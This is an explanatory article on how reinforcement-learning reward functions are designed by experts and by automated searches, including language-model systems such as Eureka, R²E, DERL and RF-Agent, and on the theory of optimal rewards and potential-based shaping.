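# How machine-designed reward functions differ from human-written ones

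## How reward functions are written by people and searched for by machines

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, and the reward function is the rule, usually a piece of code, that computes it. Specialists have long written reward functions by hand. Since at least 2010, researchers have also built automated searches that propose reward functions, train an agent on each, and keep the one whose agent does the task best. In many searches since 2023, a large language model proposes the reward functions. The resulting functions often differ from expert-written ones in their terms, their weights and the behaviour they produce.

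### States, actions, policies and returns

Opening a drawer is a convenient example because several groups have written rewards for it. In FrankaCabinet, a task for NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, a simulated Franka robot arm has to pull open a cabinet drawer. The state describes the arm and cabinet at one moment, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the hand, and how far the drawer has come out. At each step the agent receives 23 numbers that summarise the state and responds with an action of 9 numbers, which drive the arm and its fingers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from those 23 numbers, and in this kind of work it is a neural network. The simulator then works out the next state, the reward function assigns a number to what happened, and the cycle repeats.

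The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole attempt. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The E stands for an average, since the starting position and the physics can both involve chance. Learning means changing π so that J rises. Nothing in J mentions drawers, so whatever the designer wants has to reach the agent through r.

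The most literal reward for the task pays 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measures success on FrankaCabinet with such a test, 1[cabinet_pos > 0.39], which counts the drawer as open if its position exceeds 0.39. ManiSkill, another robotics benchmark, has a stricter test for a similar task: the drawer must be at least 90% open and almost at rest. Sparse rewards like these capture the goal faithfully but are hard to learn from, because an arm that begins with random movements almost never opens the drawer, so nearly every attempt scores 0. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on the sparse reward for FrankaCabinet had an average score of 0.0000.

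A shaped reward adds intermediate signals, such as a small payment for bringing the hand nearer to the handle. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, gives the usual form as a weighted sum of terms,

rₜ = w₁r₁,ₜ + w₂r₂,ₜ + … + w_K r_K,ₜ

and lists what the designer then has to get right: the choice of features, the sign of each term, the magnitudes, and the conflicts between terms. Shaping has a price. Each added term is a stand-in for the goal, and with each one there is another way for the reward to drift away from the task.

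### How an expert writes a reward

An expert usually starts by picking the variables that matter for the task from those the simulator already tracks. For the drawer, these are the positions of the hand, the fingers and the handle, the orientation of the gripper, and the drawer's opening. The expert then writes the terms, each a short formula over one or two variables, and gives each term a weight. The expert trains a policy, watches what the arm does, changes a term or a weight where the behaviour is wrong, and trains again.

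A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the value of “reward_scale”*, reproduces the formula that came out of this process for the Franka drawer. In words, it is

```
reward =  w1 * (hand near the handle)
        + w2 * (gripper turned the right way)
        + w3 * (fingers on either side of the handle)
        + w4 * (drawer opening)
        + w5 * (fingers close to the handle)
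        - w6 * (size of the motor commands)
```

The questioner wanted a way to calculate the six weights, but there was none. Someone who had evidently worked on the task replied that people generally set them by trial and error, and that this task had needed "quite a bit of parameter tuning".

Other experts have written different reward functions for the same task. MotrixLab's *Franka Open Cabinet* gives a reward of 20 × (exp(d) − 1) for a drawer open by a distance d, so each further centimetre adds more than the last. It subtracts 20 if the gripper closes while the hand is 2.5 cm or more from the handle, and it penalises fast joint movement and abrupt changes of command. Another rule, of the kind designers add after seeing a robot exploit a reward, cancels the opening reward whenever the drawer is open but the hand is more than 3 cm from the handle, so that the robot gains nothing by forcing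 the drawer open some other way.

Reward code sometimes contains traces of its revision. Ma and colleagues reprint the expert reward for PushBlock, a task in which two robot hands push two blocks to their goals. The code includes a discarded rotation term, a discarded line that would have set the reward equal to plain success, and two discarded versions of the total, both built from exponentials but with different constants. The live code computes a penalty for large actions but never adds it to the total. Ma and colleagues read this as a history of trial and error. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error.

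### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave this activity a formal statement in 2010, and Ma and colleagues adapt it. A reward design problem is a tuple

P = ⟨M, 𝓡, A_M, F⟩

M is the world model: the states, the actions, and the rule by which an action in one state leads to the next. 𝓡 is the space of reward functions that the designer may choose from. A_M is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy that it has trained in M to maximise R. F is the fitness function, which takes a finished policy and returns a single number for how well it does the task. The designer's aim is the reward function whose policy scores highest:

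R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of F(A_M(R))

Under this definition, the designer can evaluate F only by submitting a policy and getting back its score, so the only way to find out whether a reward is good is to train a policy on it. R*, the best reward, also depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of training, so a different learner may do better with a different reward.

An expert who trains, watches and revises is working on the same problem, with a good part of F in his or her head. A machine designer needs F in code. The automated version has two loops, one inside the other:

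```
given: world model M, learning algorithm A, fitness function F, designer D
best    <- nothing
history <- empty

repeat N times:                                  # OUTER LOOP
    R_1 ... R_K <- D(history)                    # propose K reward functions
    for each R_k:
        policy <- fresh neural network
        repeat until the training budget runs out:     # INNER LOOP (this is A)
            run policy in M and compute rewards with R_k
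            adjust policy so that its return under R_k rises
        score_k <- F(policy)
    best    <- highest-scoring reward function so far
    history <- update with rewards, scores and training records

return best
```

The agent in the inner loop learns only from R_k, and the outer loop uses only F to choose which R_k to keep. People write F whether a person or a machine designs the reward, and for many tasks, including FrankaCabinet, F is the same as the sparse reward.

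### Four kinds of machine designer

The pseudocode does not specify what D may change from one candidate to the next. Machine designers differ most in what they may change and, relatedly, in how much human knowledge they start from.

The narrowest search keeps the expert's formula and adjusts only its numbers. For the drawer, a person would write the six terms and the machine would look for the six weights. Bai and colleagues report that Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that builds new candidates from the best old ones, to set both the weights of a shaping reward and the learner's settings for agents that had to capture food. Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, also belongs here because people define the possible terms in advance, and a language model picks among them and fills in their parameters. In this kind of search, the expert still decides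 nearly everything, including which variables matter and how each one enters the reward.

Genetic programming changes the formula as well. Each candidate is a small program in the form of a tree, with variables at the leaves and operations such as addition or multiplication at the forks. The search swaps branches between good candidates, alters others at random, and runs the resulting programs to see how they perform. Niekum, Barto and Spector applied the method to reward functions in 2010. Ma and colleagues class this work with searches over parameters in a template, but Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, more accurately describe it as genetic programming over primitives. People still supply the primitives, which are the variables and operations, but the search determines how they are combined. It can therefore produce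 a product of two distances or a term with a surprising sign that no person proposed.

A language model that writes free-form code has no fixed list of parts. The only task-specific input people give it is a one-sentence description, the environment's code and the fitness function, which is less than genetic programming usually gets. It still relies on human knowledge, however. The environment's code contains variables that people have already chosen, computed and named, such as the position at which a gripper should grasp the drawer. The model was also trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. Ma and colleagues argue that the training data of GPT-4, the model behind Eureka, probably included little about their benchmarks, which appeared at about the time those data end (September 2021) or later. They also grant that reinforcement-learning researchers already knew many of the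 Isaac Gym tasks from other implementations, so the data may well have included expert rewards for closely related tasks.

In all these designs, the proposer stays the same throughout the search. A frozen language model can read about earlier results in its prompt, but its weights do not change. DERL, a system by Cheng and colleagues, also trains the proposer. A language model with half a billion parameters writes a group of reward functions, and DERL trains a policy on each and scores it on held-out validation tasks. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the proposer's own reward, which makes the proposer more likely to write formulas like the better ones.

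DERL also has less freedom than Eureka because its proposer can only combine a few human-written primitives with weights and arithmetic, rather than write arbitrary code. This keeps every proposal executable and the search small. On text-based household and science tasks, there are four primitives. The first, g₁, is 1 if the agent completes the task. The others, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are the average scores of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, under a checking rule that people also wrote. One possible reward is g₁ + g₂·(g₃/2) − g₄/3, which gives 1.25 for a successful attempt with g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0. DERL is close to genetic programming in what it can change, and it starts with considerably more information about the task than Eureka does.

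### Eureka step by step

Most later papers in this area compare their systems with Eureka. Ma and colleagues published it in 2023, tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, and report that its rewards beat the expert's on 83% of them.

The first step is to give GPT-4 a prompt containing a general instruction to act as a reward engineer, the task description ("To open the cabinet door"), and the environment's source code without any reward code. A script cuts the source down to the part that computes the agent's observations, which saves money, fits the model's limited context, and hides the simulator's internals from the model. The generic instructions require the code to use only variables that the environment defines and to return each term separately alongside the total. If the code squashes a term with an exponential or a similar function, it must give that term its own "temperature", a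 constant that sets how sharply the term responds.

GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some do not run, but because the samples are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially as their number grows. With 16, Ma and colleagues always had at least one working program in the first iteration. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) trains one policy on each working reward function, and F scores the policy.

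Eureka next gives GPT-4 feedback that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. A score alone shows that a reward is poor but not why. Because every candidate returns its terms separately, Eureka can record each term's value at intervals during training and give these values to GPT-4 as text, along with the fitness scores and the lengths of the attempts. The feedback comes with advice like that an experienced engineer would give a beginner. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent is not managing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is far larger than the rest, GPT-4 should bring it into range.

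In one of their examples, a humanoid has to run as fast as possible. The reward had a term for forward speed, which climbed from about 1 to above 200 during training, and a term for upright posture, which stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term was barely changing, raised the temperatures of both terms, and added a penalty for effort. At the speed and height the agent had reached, the new formulas work out to roughly 2.9 for speed and 1.1 for posture, which is far more balanced. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Some of the gain may be luck, because each figure comes from a single training run and the second is from the best run of a new batch, but the edit does follow from the training statistics.

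Eureka puts the best reward of the batch and its reflection into the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on that reward. Eureka discards the rest of the conversation, so each batch depends only on the best reward from the previous one and its reflection. The run ends after five iterations and returns the highest-scoring reward from any of them. Eureka makes five runs from scratch for each task because any one run can get stuck on a mediocre idea.

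Each Eureka run has five iterations of 16 candidates, or 80 in total, so five runs produce 400 candidate reward functions per task. This is an upper limit, because programs that crash never train an agent. Over 29 tasks the limit is 11,600. No expert tries anything like 400 versions of a reward by hand, and the machine could not have done so on older simulators either. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) moved both the physics and the neural network onto the graphics processor, and they report training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with conventional set-ups. One Eureka run of 80 candidates took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. At a hundredth of the speed, it could have taken more than three months.

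Two training runs on the same reward can end with different scores, so the top score in a search of 400 single runs probably reflects luck as well as a good reward. Ma and colleagues therefore train five new policies on the final reward and report their average score.

They also tested whether each part of the loop improves the results. Two iterations of 16 attempts each gave better rewards than 32 first attempts, so revision brings gains that more sampling does not. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the statistics for each term, the average score relative to the expert reward fell by 28.6% on the Isaac Gym tasks, and it fell most for the robots with the most variables.

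For the drawer, one of the rewards that Eureka found reads, in mathematical form,

R = 1/(1 + 20h) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x)

where h is the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r are the distances of the two fingers from it, and x is the drawer's opening. The first two terms can never exceed 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,440 at the success threshold of 0.39 (arithmetic). The expert's orientation term and penalty on motor commands are both absent, and once the drawer is well on its way a single exponential swamps everything else, in spite of the advice to keep terms in proportion.

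Eureka depends on a fitness function that someone can write down, which is easy for "open by more than 0.39" but hard for running "in a stable gait". For goals that are hard to specify, Ma and colleagues let a person watch the trained agent and type comments in place of the automatic reflection.

### What later systems change

Much of the work after Eureka keeps its two loops but changes how results inform new proposals. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, REvolve maintains a population of rewards and uses human judgements to rank the resulting behaviour with Elo ratings, as in competitive chess. RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to decide which earlier reward to develop further. DERL, as described above, trains the proposer.

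R²E, Chang and colleagues' own system, addresses a weakness in Eureka, which builds each batch of rewards only on the one before. If the fourth batch is worse than the third, Eureka still builds the fifth on the fourth, and it never gives GPT-4 the better reward again during that run. R²E keeps a pool of the five best rewards from any iteration and draws on it for every new prompt. It also divides its 16 candidates per iteration among three prompts: Explorer, for rewards with unfamiliar terms; Guardian, for small stabilising changes to the current best reward; and Evolver, for combinations of two good rewards. Explorer's share shrinks as the search goes on.

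## Why the best reward for learning can differ from the goal

Every search described so far begins with a fitness function F, and the simplest reward would be F itself. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning similarly advises that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found exceptions in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which tested thousands of reward functions in two small simulated worlds. The functions that produced the fittest agents rewarded things that F ignores, such as avoiding thirst or opening boxes with no food.

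### The optimal reward

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function for a learner A as

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(R), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

To evaluate one candidate R, the researcher draws an environment M from a distribution P and lets A learn in M for a whole lifetime with R as its reward. F then scores the lifetime's history h, the record of everything the agent observed and did. The two E's average this score over environments and over chance differences between lifetimes.

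Here F scores the agent's whole history, including its early mistakes, whereas in Ma and colleagues' version of the problem it scores the finished policy. A reward that leads to a decent policy quickly can therefore score higher than one that leads to a perfect policy too late.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward both defines the goal by which the designer judges the agent and guides the agent's behaviour. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates these roles. In the formula, F defines the goal and R guides the agent. If 𝓡 includes a reward that gives the agent F directly, R* does at least as well as that reward by definition. Whether some other reward does strictly better has to be tested by experiment.

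### Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes

Both of the 2009 worlds are 6×6 grids that walls divide into four rooms, with gaps to walk through. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. After every step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

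Here α is the learning rate, r the reward just received, and s′ the new state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random.

In Hungry-Thirsty, one corner of the grid has food and another has water, and the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and F counts the steps without hunger over a life of 75,000 steps. Drinking adds nothing to F, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so it has to keep walking between the two corners.

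Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had a thirst penalty, and fitness peaked sharply when that penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely. The bottom row oddly gives a larger reward for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty. Singh and colleagues leave those states out of their analysis because they are so rare, and the difference may mean little.

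In Boxes, two corners hold boxes instead. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. F is the number of meals eaten. In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first half.

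The search covered 54,000 rewards. An expanded account from 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, lists the winners alongside the best rewards that respond only to meals:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best meals-only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best meals-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
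| Just ate, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both winning rewards score hungry states with a half-open box higher than other hungry states. When the food arrives late, this teaches the agent to find and open the boxes during the 10,000 steps without food, so it starts eating at nearly full speed as soon as food appears. An agent rewarded only for meals doesn't begin to learn that opening boxes leads to food until the food appears.

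The best rewards also change the agent's routine. With a meals-only reward, the agent mostly waits by one box until it shuts, which takes ten steps on average. Walking to the other box takes fewer steps on average, and agents with the best reward run back and forth and eat from both. Here too, a search can produce rewards that go too far, since some kept both boxes open even more often but left the agent too little time to eat.

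Singh and colleagues gave the meals-only rewards a fair chance. They used the best α and ε from a coarse grid for each reward, and they allowed the meals-only rewards to include a small penalty for every hungry step. The penalty helps exploration because the Q table starts near zero, so actions the agent has tried without success fall below zero and untried ones look better. Rewards that were positive for meals and exactly zero otherwise did far worse. The best reward's lead over the best meals-only reward was highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵), though they show its size only as curves. They also built the worlds themselves and chose the rate at which boxes shut so that walking between them would be worthwhile. The experiments therefore prove that such gains exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

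### The argument from the learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain the gains by the limits of the learner. Their argument has five steps:

1. The designer judges an agent only by how well its behaviour serves the designer's goal.
2. The designer can build only some of the agents that are possible in principle. Computing power limits how far ahead an agent plans, how much of the past it remembers and how detailed its model of the world is, and a short life limits how much it learns.
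3. With the designer's goal as its reward, the best agent the designer can build may therefore fall short of the best possible agent.
4. The reward is one more setting that changes behaviour. With a different reward, the same limited agent does different things, and some of them may serve the goal better.
5. The goal itself remains available as a reward, so picking the best reward cannot make the expected result worse.

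The argument depends most on the fourth step, which is not obviously true. Sorg grants that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too. The different reward has to encourage behaviour that the agent can manage and that also serves the goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that such rewards exist for many environments and many kinds of limit, and they tested the idea on several.

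One test limited how far ahead the agent could plan. A simulated bird lives in a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm but may need to plan eight steps ahead to reach it. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is further away, all its actions look equally good. The search for a reward function could add a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. A bird that plans zero steps ahead acts randomly whatever its reward, and one that plans eight or more already behaves as well as possible with a plain reward for eating worms. At planning depths between these, the bonus made the bird explore systematically, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two more steps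 ahead.

Taking away the bird's view of the worm produced a much larger effect. In this version the bird notices the worm only when standing on it and does not remember which corridors it has just checked. Its model predicts worms wherever it has found them before, so it keeps returning to the same spot. Singh and colleagues report these averages for a life of 10,000 steps:

| Behaviour or reward | Worms eaten |
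|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | 1.1 |
| Random actions | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to the bonus for neglected actions and only 0.147 to eating. Rewarding this bird for exactly what the designer wants is far worse than giving it no reward.

In a third world, called Dark Room, the bird's model is wrong about a dark room because its location sensor cannot tell the two squares inside apart. With the plain reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. The best reward includes a heavy penalty for places where the model's recent predictions have failed. With that reward, the bird goes around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and close to the 0.0903 of the best route that avoids the room.

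An agent with no limits, by contrast, gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Sorg defines this unbounded agent as the best of all possible rules for turning a history into an action. When its reward is the designer's goal, it already achieves the highest expected score that any agent could. It may still be ignorant of its environment, but it explores as well as its knowledge allows. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that a creature would do best by caring only about its number of descendants if it fully understood how the world works, but that without this understanding it does better if it also cares about food and sex.

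### Potential-based shaping

A designer can add terms to a reward function without changing the goal by choosing them from a family that preserves it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to terms outside this family. Sorg describes a typical failure in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it went in circles.

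To avoid this, the designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, riding from 50 metres away to 40 pays 10, riding back costs 10, and a full circle pays nothing.

To see why the goal survives, add up the extra payments over H steps, each with its discount:

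[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴴΦ(s_H) − γᴴ⁻¹Φ(s_{H−1})] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as H grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

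The guarantee covers the optimal policy, not the policy that a limited learner reaches. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped Q-learner whose table starts at the potentials. The Boxes experiment contains an example. If Φ is 1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the shaping term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step. The best meals-only reward for late food gives 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise, which equals 0.51 per meal plus this term. Its penalty for hunger therefore has the same effect as starting the table one point higher. Such effects are temporary, because experience gradually overwrites the starting values.

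The searched rewards for thirst, boxes and neglected actions do not have the potential-based form, and Singh and colleagues argue that they would not work if they did. A shaping term for opening boxes would help with food that arrives late only if its influence outlasted 10,000 steps without a meal, and the bird that cannot see its worm has to keep exploring all its life. Sorg adds a more general reason. The extra reward from potential-based shaping depends only on where a path begins and ends and how long it is, so two equally long routes between the same states always receive the same amount. An ordinary reward can favour one of the routes, such as the one that avoids the dark room.

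With this freedom, a searched reward is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The designer relies instead on the outer loop's measurements of F, which cover only one learner, one length of training and the environments sampled.

### Whether a better learner would make such rewards unnecessary

If special rewards only make up for a learner's weaknesses, removing those weaknesses, where a designer can, works better than improving the reward. This is true in the limit, as the bird with eight steps of planning shows. Sorg and colleagues also built a bird that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. Over 200,000 steps it ate 0.1153 worms per step, against 0.0745 for the forgetful bird with its best reward.

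Often the designer cannot give the agent a deeper planner or a larger memory, because either would use more computing power at every step the agent takes. A reward search runs only once, though it can require a lot of computation, since an exhaustive search simulates many lifetimes for each of tens of thousands of rewards. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) offered a method that needs less computation and adjusts the reward in small steps during the agent's own life.

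Improving a very weak learner can increase the benefit it gets from a special reward, because that benefit is largest for learners of middling ability. Sorg and colleagues tested a two-link robot arm that has to swing its tip above a line, and let the search add a reward for the tip's height. The learner with the least detailed representation of the arm's position couldn't use the extra information, but all the others benefited from it.

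Present-day learners are far from unbounded in Sorg's sense. An unbounded agent would need only the sparse reward for FrankaCabinet, whereas the agents that Chang and colleagues trained on that reward scored 0.0000. The objection therefore holds for unbounded agents, but it gives little reason to expect PPO to learn tasks like this without shaped rewards.

An old reward can become harmful when the learner improves. A bird that sees the worm and plans far enough doesn't need a reward that weights novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and would probably eat less because of it. The penalty in Dark Room is safer because it depends on the model's errors, so it would shrink towards zero if the bird acquired a correct model.

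### What the theory predicts about searched rewards

The best reward, R*, depends on the learner, the environments and the length of life, so it may change when any of them does. Sorg tested this in the Fish-or-Bait world, where a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1.0. The agent can stand in one corner and eat worms, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish. Fishing scores higher, but the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn it.

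Sorg searched separately for the best reward for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward favours eating worms and heavily penalises eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much. In that time the agent could learn to fish but would not have time to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favours eating fish and penalises eating worms, which the agent needs as bait. An agent rewarded with the designer's own values needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before fishing was worthwhile, even after Sorg added the most helpful constant to those values. The turning point also depends on ε, which sets how often the agent acts randomly. An agent with a higher ε has more trouble carrying a worm across the grid without eating it, and the best reward for it favours worms up to longer lifetimes.

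A reward from the 25,000-step search would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that lives twice as long, because it would keep penalizing the agent for catching fish. For the same reason, the theory does not guarantee that Eureka's rewards remain the best for an algorithm other than PPO, a longer run or different physics. Booth and colleagues later returned to Hungry-Thirsty to examine how human-written rewards depend on the learner.

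A reward designed for one world can also work in another. Sorg and colleagues tested the reward they had found for Dark Room in a second world, where a fan blows the bird back from the direct route and the bird's model misjudges the wind. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as the 0.0806 it ate with the reward found for that world, and far more than the 0.0335 it ate with the plain reward. The bird's model is the same in both worlds and is wrong in one place in each, and a penalty for prediction errors works in both. Two worlds by the same designers are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a reward will carry over to worlds where the learner has the same limitation and do worse in others.

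The theory also predicts that reward search should help little when a plain reward for success already leads the learner to nearly optimal behaviour. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector list three more promising cases: tasks that vary from one lifetime to the next, environments that change during a lifetime, and lifetimes too short for slow learning.

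## Whether machine-designed rewards train better agents

In most published comparisons, agents that learn from a machine-designed reward do the task at least as well as agents that learn from the expert reward. Here, calling one reward "better" than another means only that the same learner reaches a higher fitness F with it after the same amount of training.

A higher F does not always mean behaviour closer to what the designer wanted. Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid whose F is its forward speed. They showed 20 students two videos in random order. One showed an agent from a Eureka search guided by a person's typed comments, and the other showed the agent from the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the agent from the guided search, although it ran a little slower.

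The success test, F, can even contradict the written task. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that different people may write the task description and the success test, with different goals in mind. This seems to have happened with DoorOpenInward, one of Eureka's benchmark tasks. Its official description, which Ma and colleagues gave to GPT-4 word for word, says the task is to close an open door. Its success test requires a variable called door_handle_dist to exceed 0.5, which fits a door that ends up open. A reward function can score well on this task only if it follows the test instead of the description. To fix such conflicts, Heng and colleagues have a second language model rewrite the description to agree with the test before the search begins.

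### Eureka's comparison with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues used nine tasks from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two simulated hands do things like pour from a kettle or unscrew a bottle cap. The expert rewards came with the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained agents on every reward using PPO with the same settings. In each of a reward's five final runs, they measured F at ten checkpoints and counted only the highest value.

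Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert's on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. The total is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the often-quoted claim that Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of tasks appears to count ties as wins. Ma and colleagues also tested one task in another simulator, MuJoCo, where a humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one.

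Eureka's advantage over the expert comes from its search. On average, the best rewards from the first batch did worse than the expert's, and Eureka overtook the expert only in later iterations. With the same number of samples, even the first batch did better than Language to Rewards, the template system, although Ma and colleagues had built that system's templates largely from terms in the expert's rewards. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on the robot hand tasks.

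Across the 100 training runs on Bi-DexHands, Eureka's lead over the expert rewards is statistically significant. The test accounts for chance differences between training runs but not between searches, because each task contributes only one final reward. Taking the best of ten checkpoints may also favour Eureka slightly, because it picks out the peaks when performance fluctuates, and Ma and colleagues report that training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the expert's.

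When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, scores dropped but still matched or beat the expert's on most Isaac Gym tasks. The 28.6% drop without reward reflection is an average over the independent searches on each task, whereas the main results use the best search.

### The human normalized score

Isaac Gym tasks measure F in different units, such as speed, distance or the number of successful rotations. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues compute

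human normalized score = (F_machine − F_sparse) / |F_expert − F_sparse|

where each F is the fitness that agents reach with that reward. For example, in Chang and colleagues' experiments with Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run, the sparse reward led to 1.00, the expert reward to 6.33 and R²E's reward to 7.26. R²E's score is therefore 6.26/5.33, or about 1.18. A score of 0 means no improvement on the sparse reward, and 1 normally means a tie with the expert. If the expert reward does worse than the sparse one, though, a machine reward that ties with the expert gets −1.

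The score is a ratio, so it can become very large when the expert reward barely improves on the sparse one. One of Eureka's rewards for the FrankaCabinet drawer task scored 11.98. Success on that task cannot exceed 100%, so the expert reward raised the success rate by at most 1/11.98, about 8 percentage points, over the sparse reward.

Because a few extreme scores would dominate an average, Ma and colleagues raised every score below 0 to 0 and lowered every score above 3 to 3 before averaging over the 29 tasks. Their "average normalized improvement" of 52% corresponds to an average score of about 1.52. Without the upper limit, a single score of 11.98 would have added 0.31 to that average.

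Under these limits, a win can raise a task's score by up to 2 relative to a tie, but a loss can lower it by at most 1. Suppose a machine reward produces three times the expert's gain on one task and a third of it on another. The scores are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, a 67% "improvement" from an even contest. The 52% figure therefore does not mean that agents succeed 52% more often, and it would probably be positive even if neither designer were better overall.

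### Later searches on the same tasks

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, replaced Eureka's batches with a tree. Each node holds a reward function, the reasoning behind it, the fitness of its agents and the record of their training. To decide which reward to develop next, RF-Agent starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ [ √(2 ln(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v ]

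Q reflects the best fitness in that branch. N counts visits, so the square root is larger for branches visited less often. The language model supplies v, a rescaled estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps early on, when nearly every candidate has a fitness of zero. λ shrinks during the search, so RF-Agent explores at first and later concentrates on the best branches.

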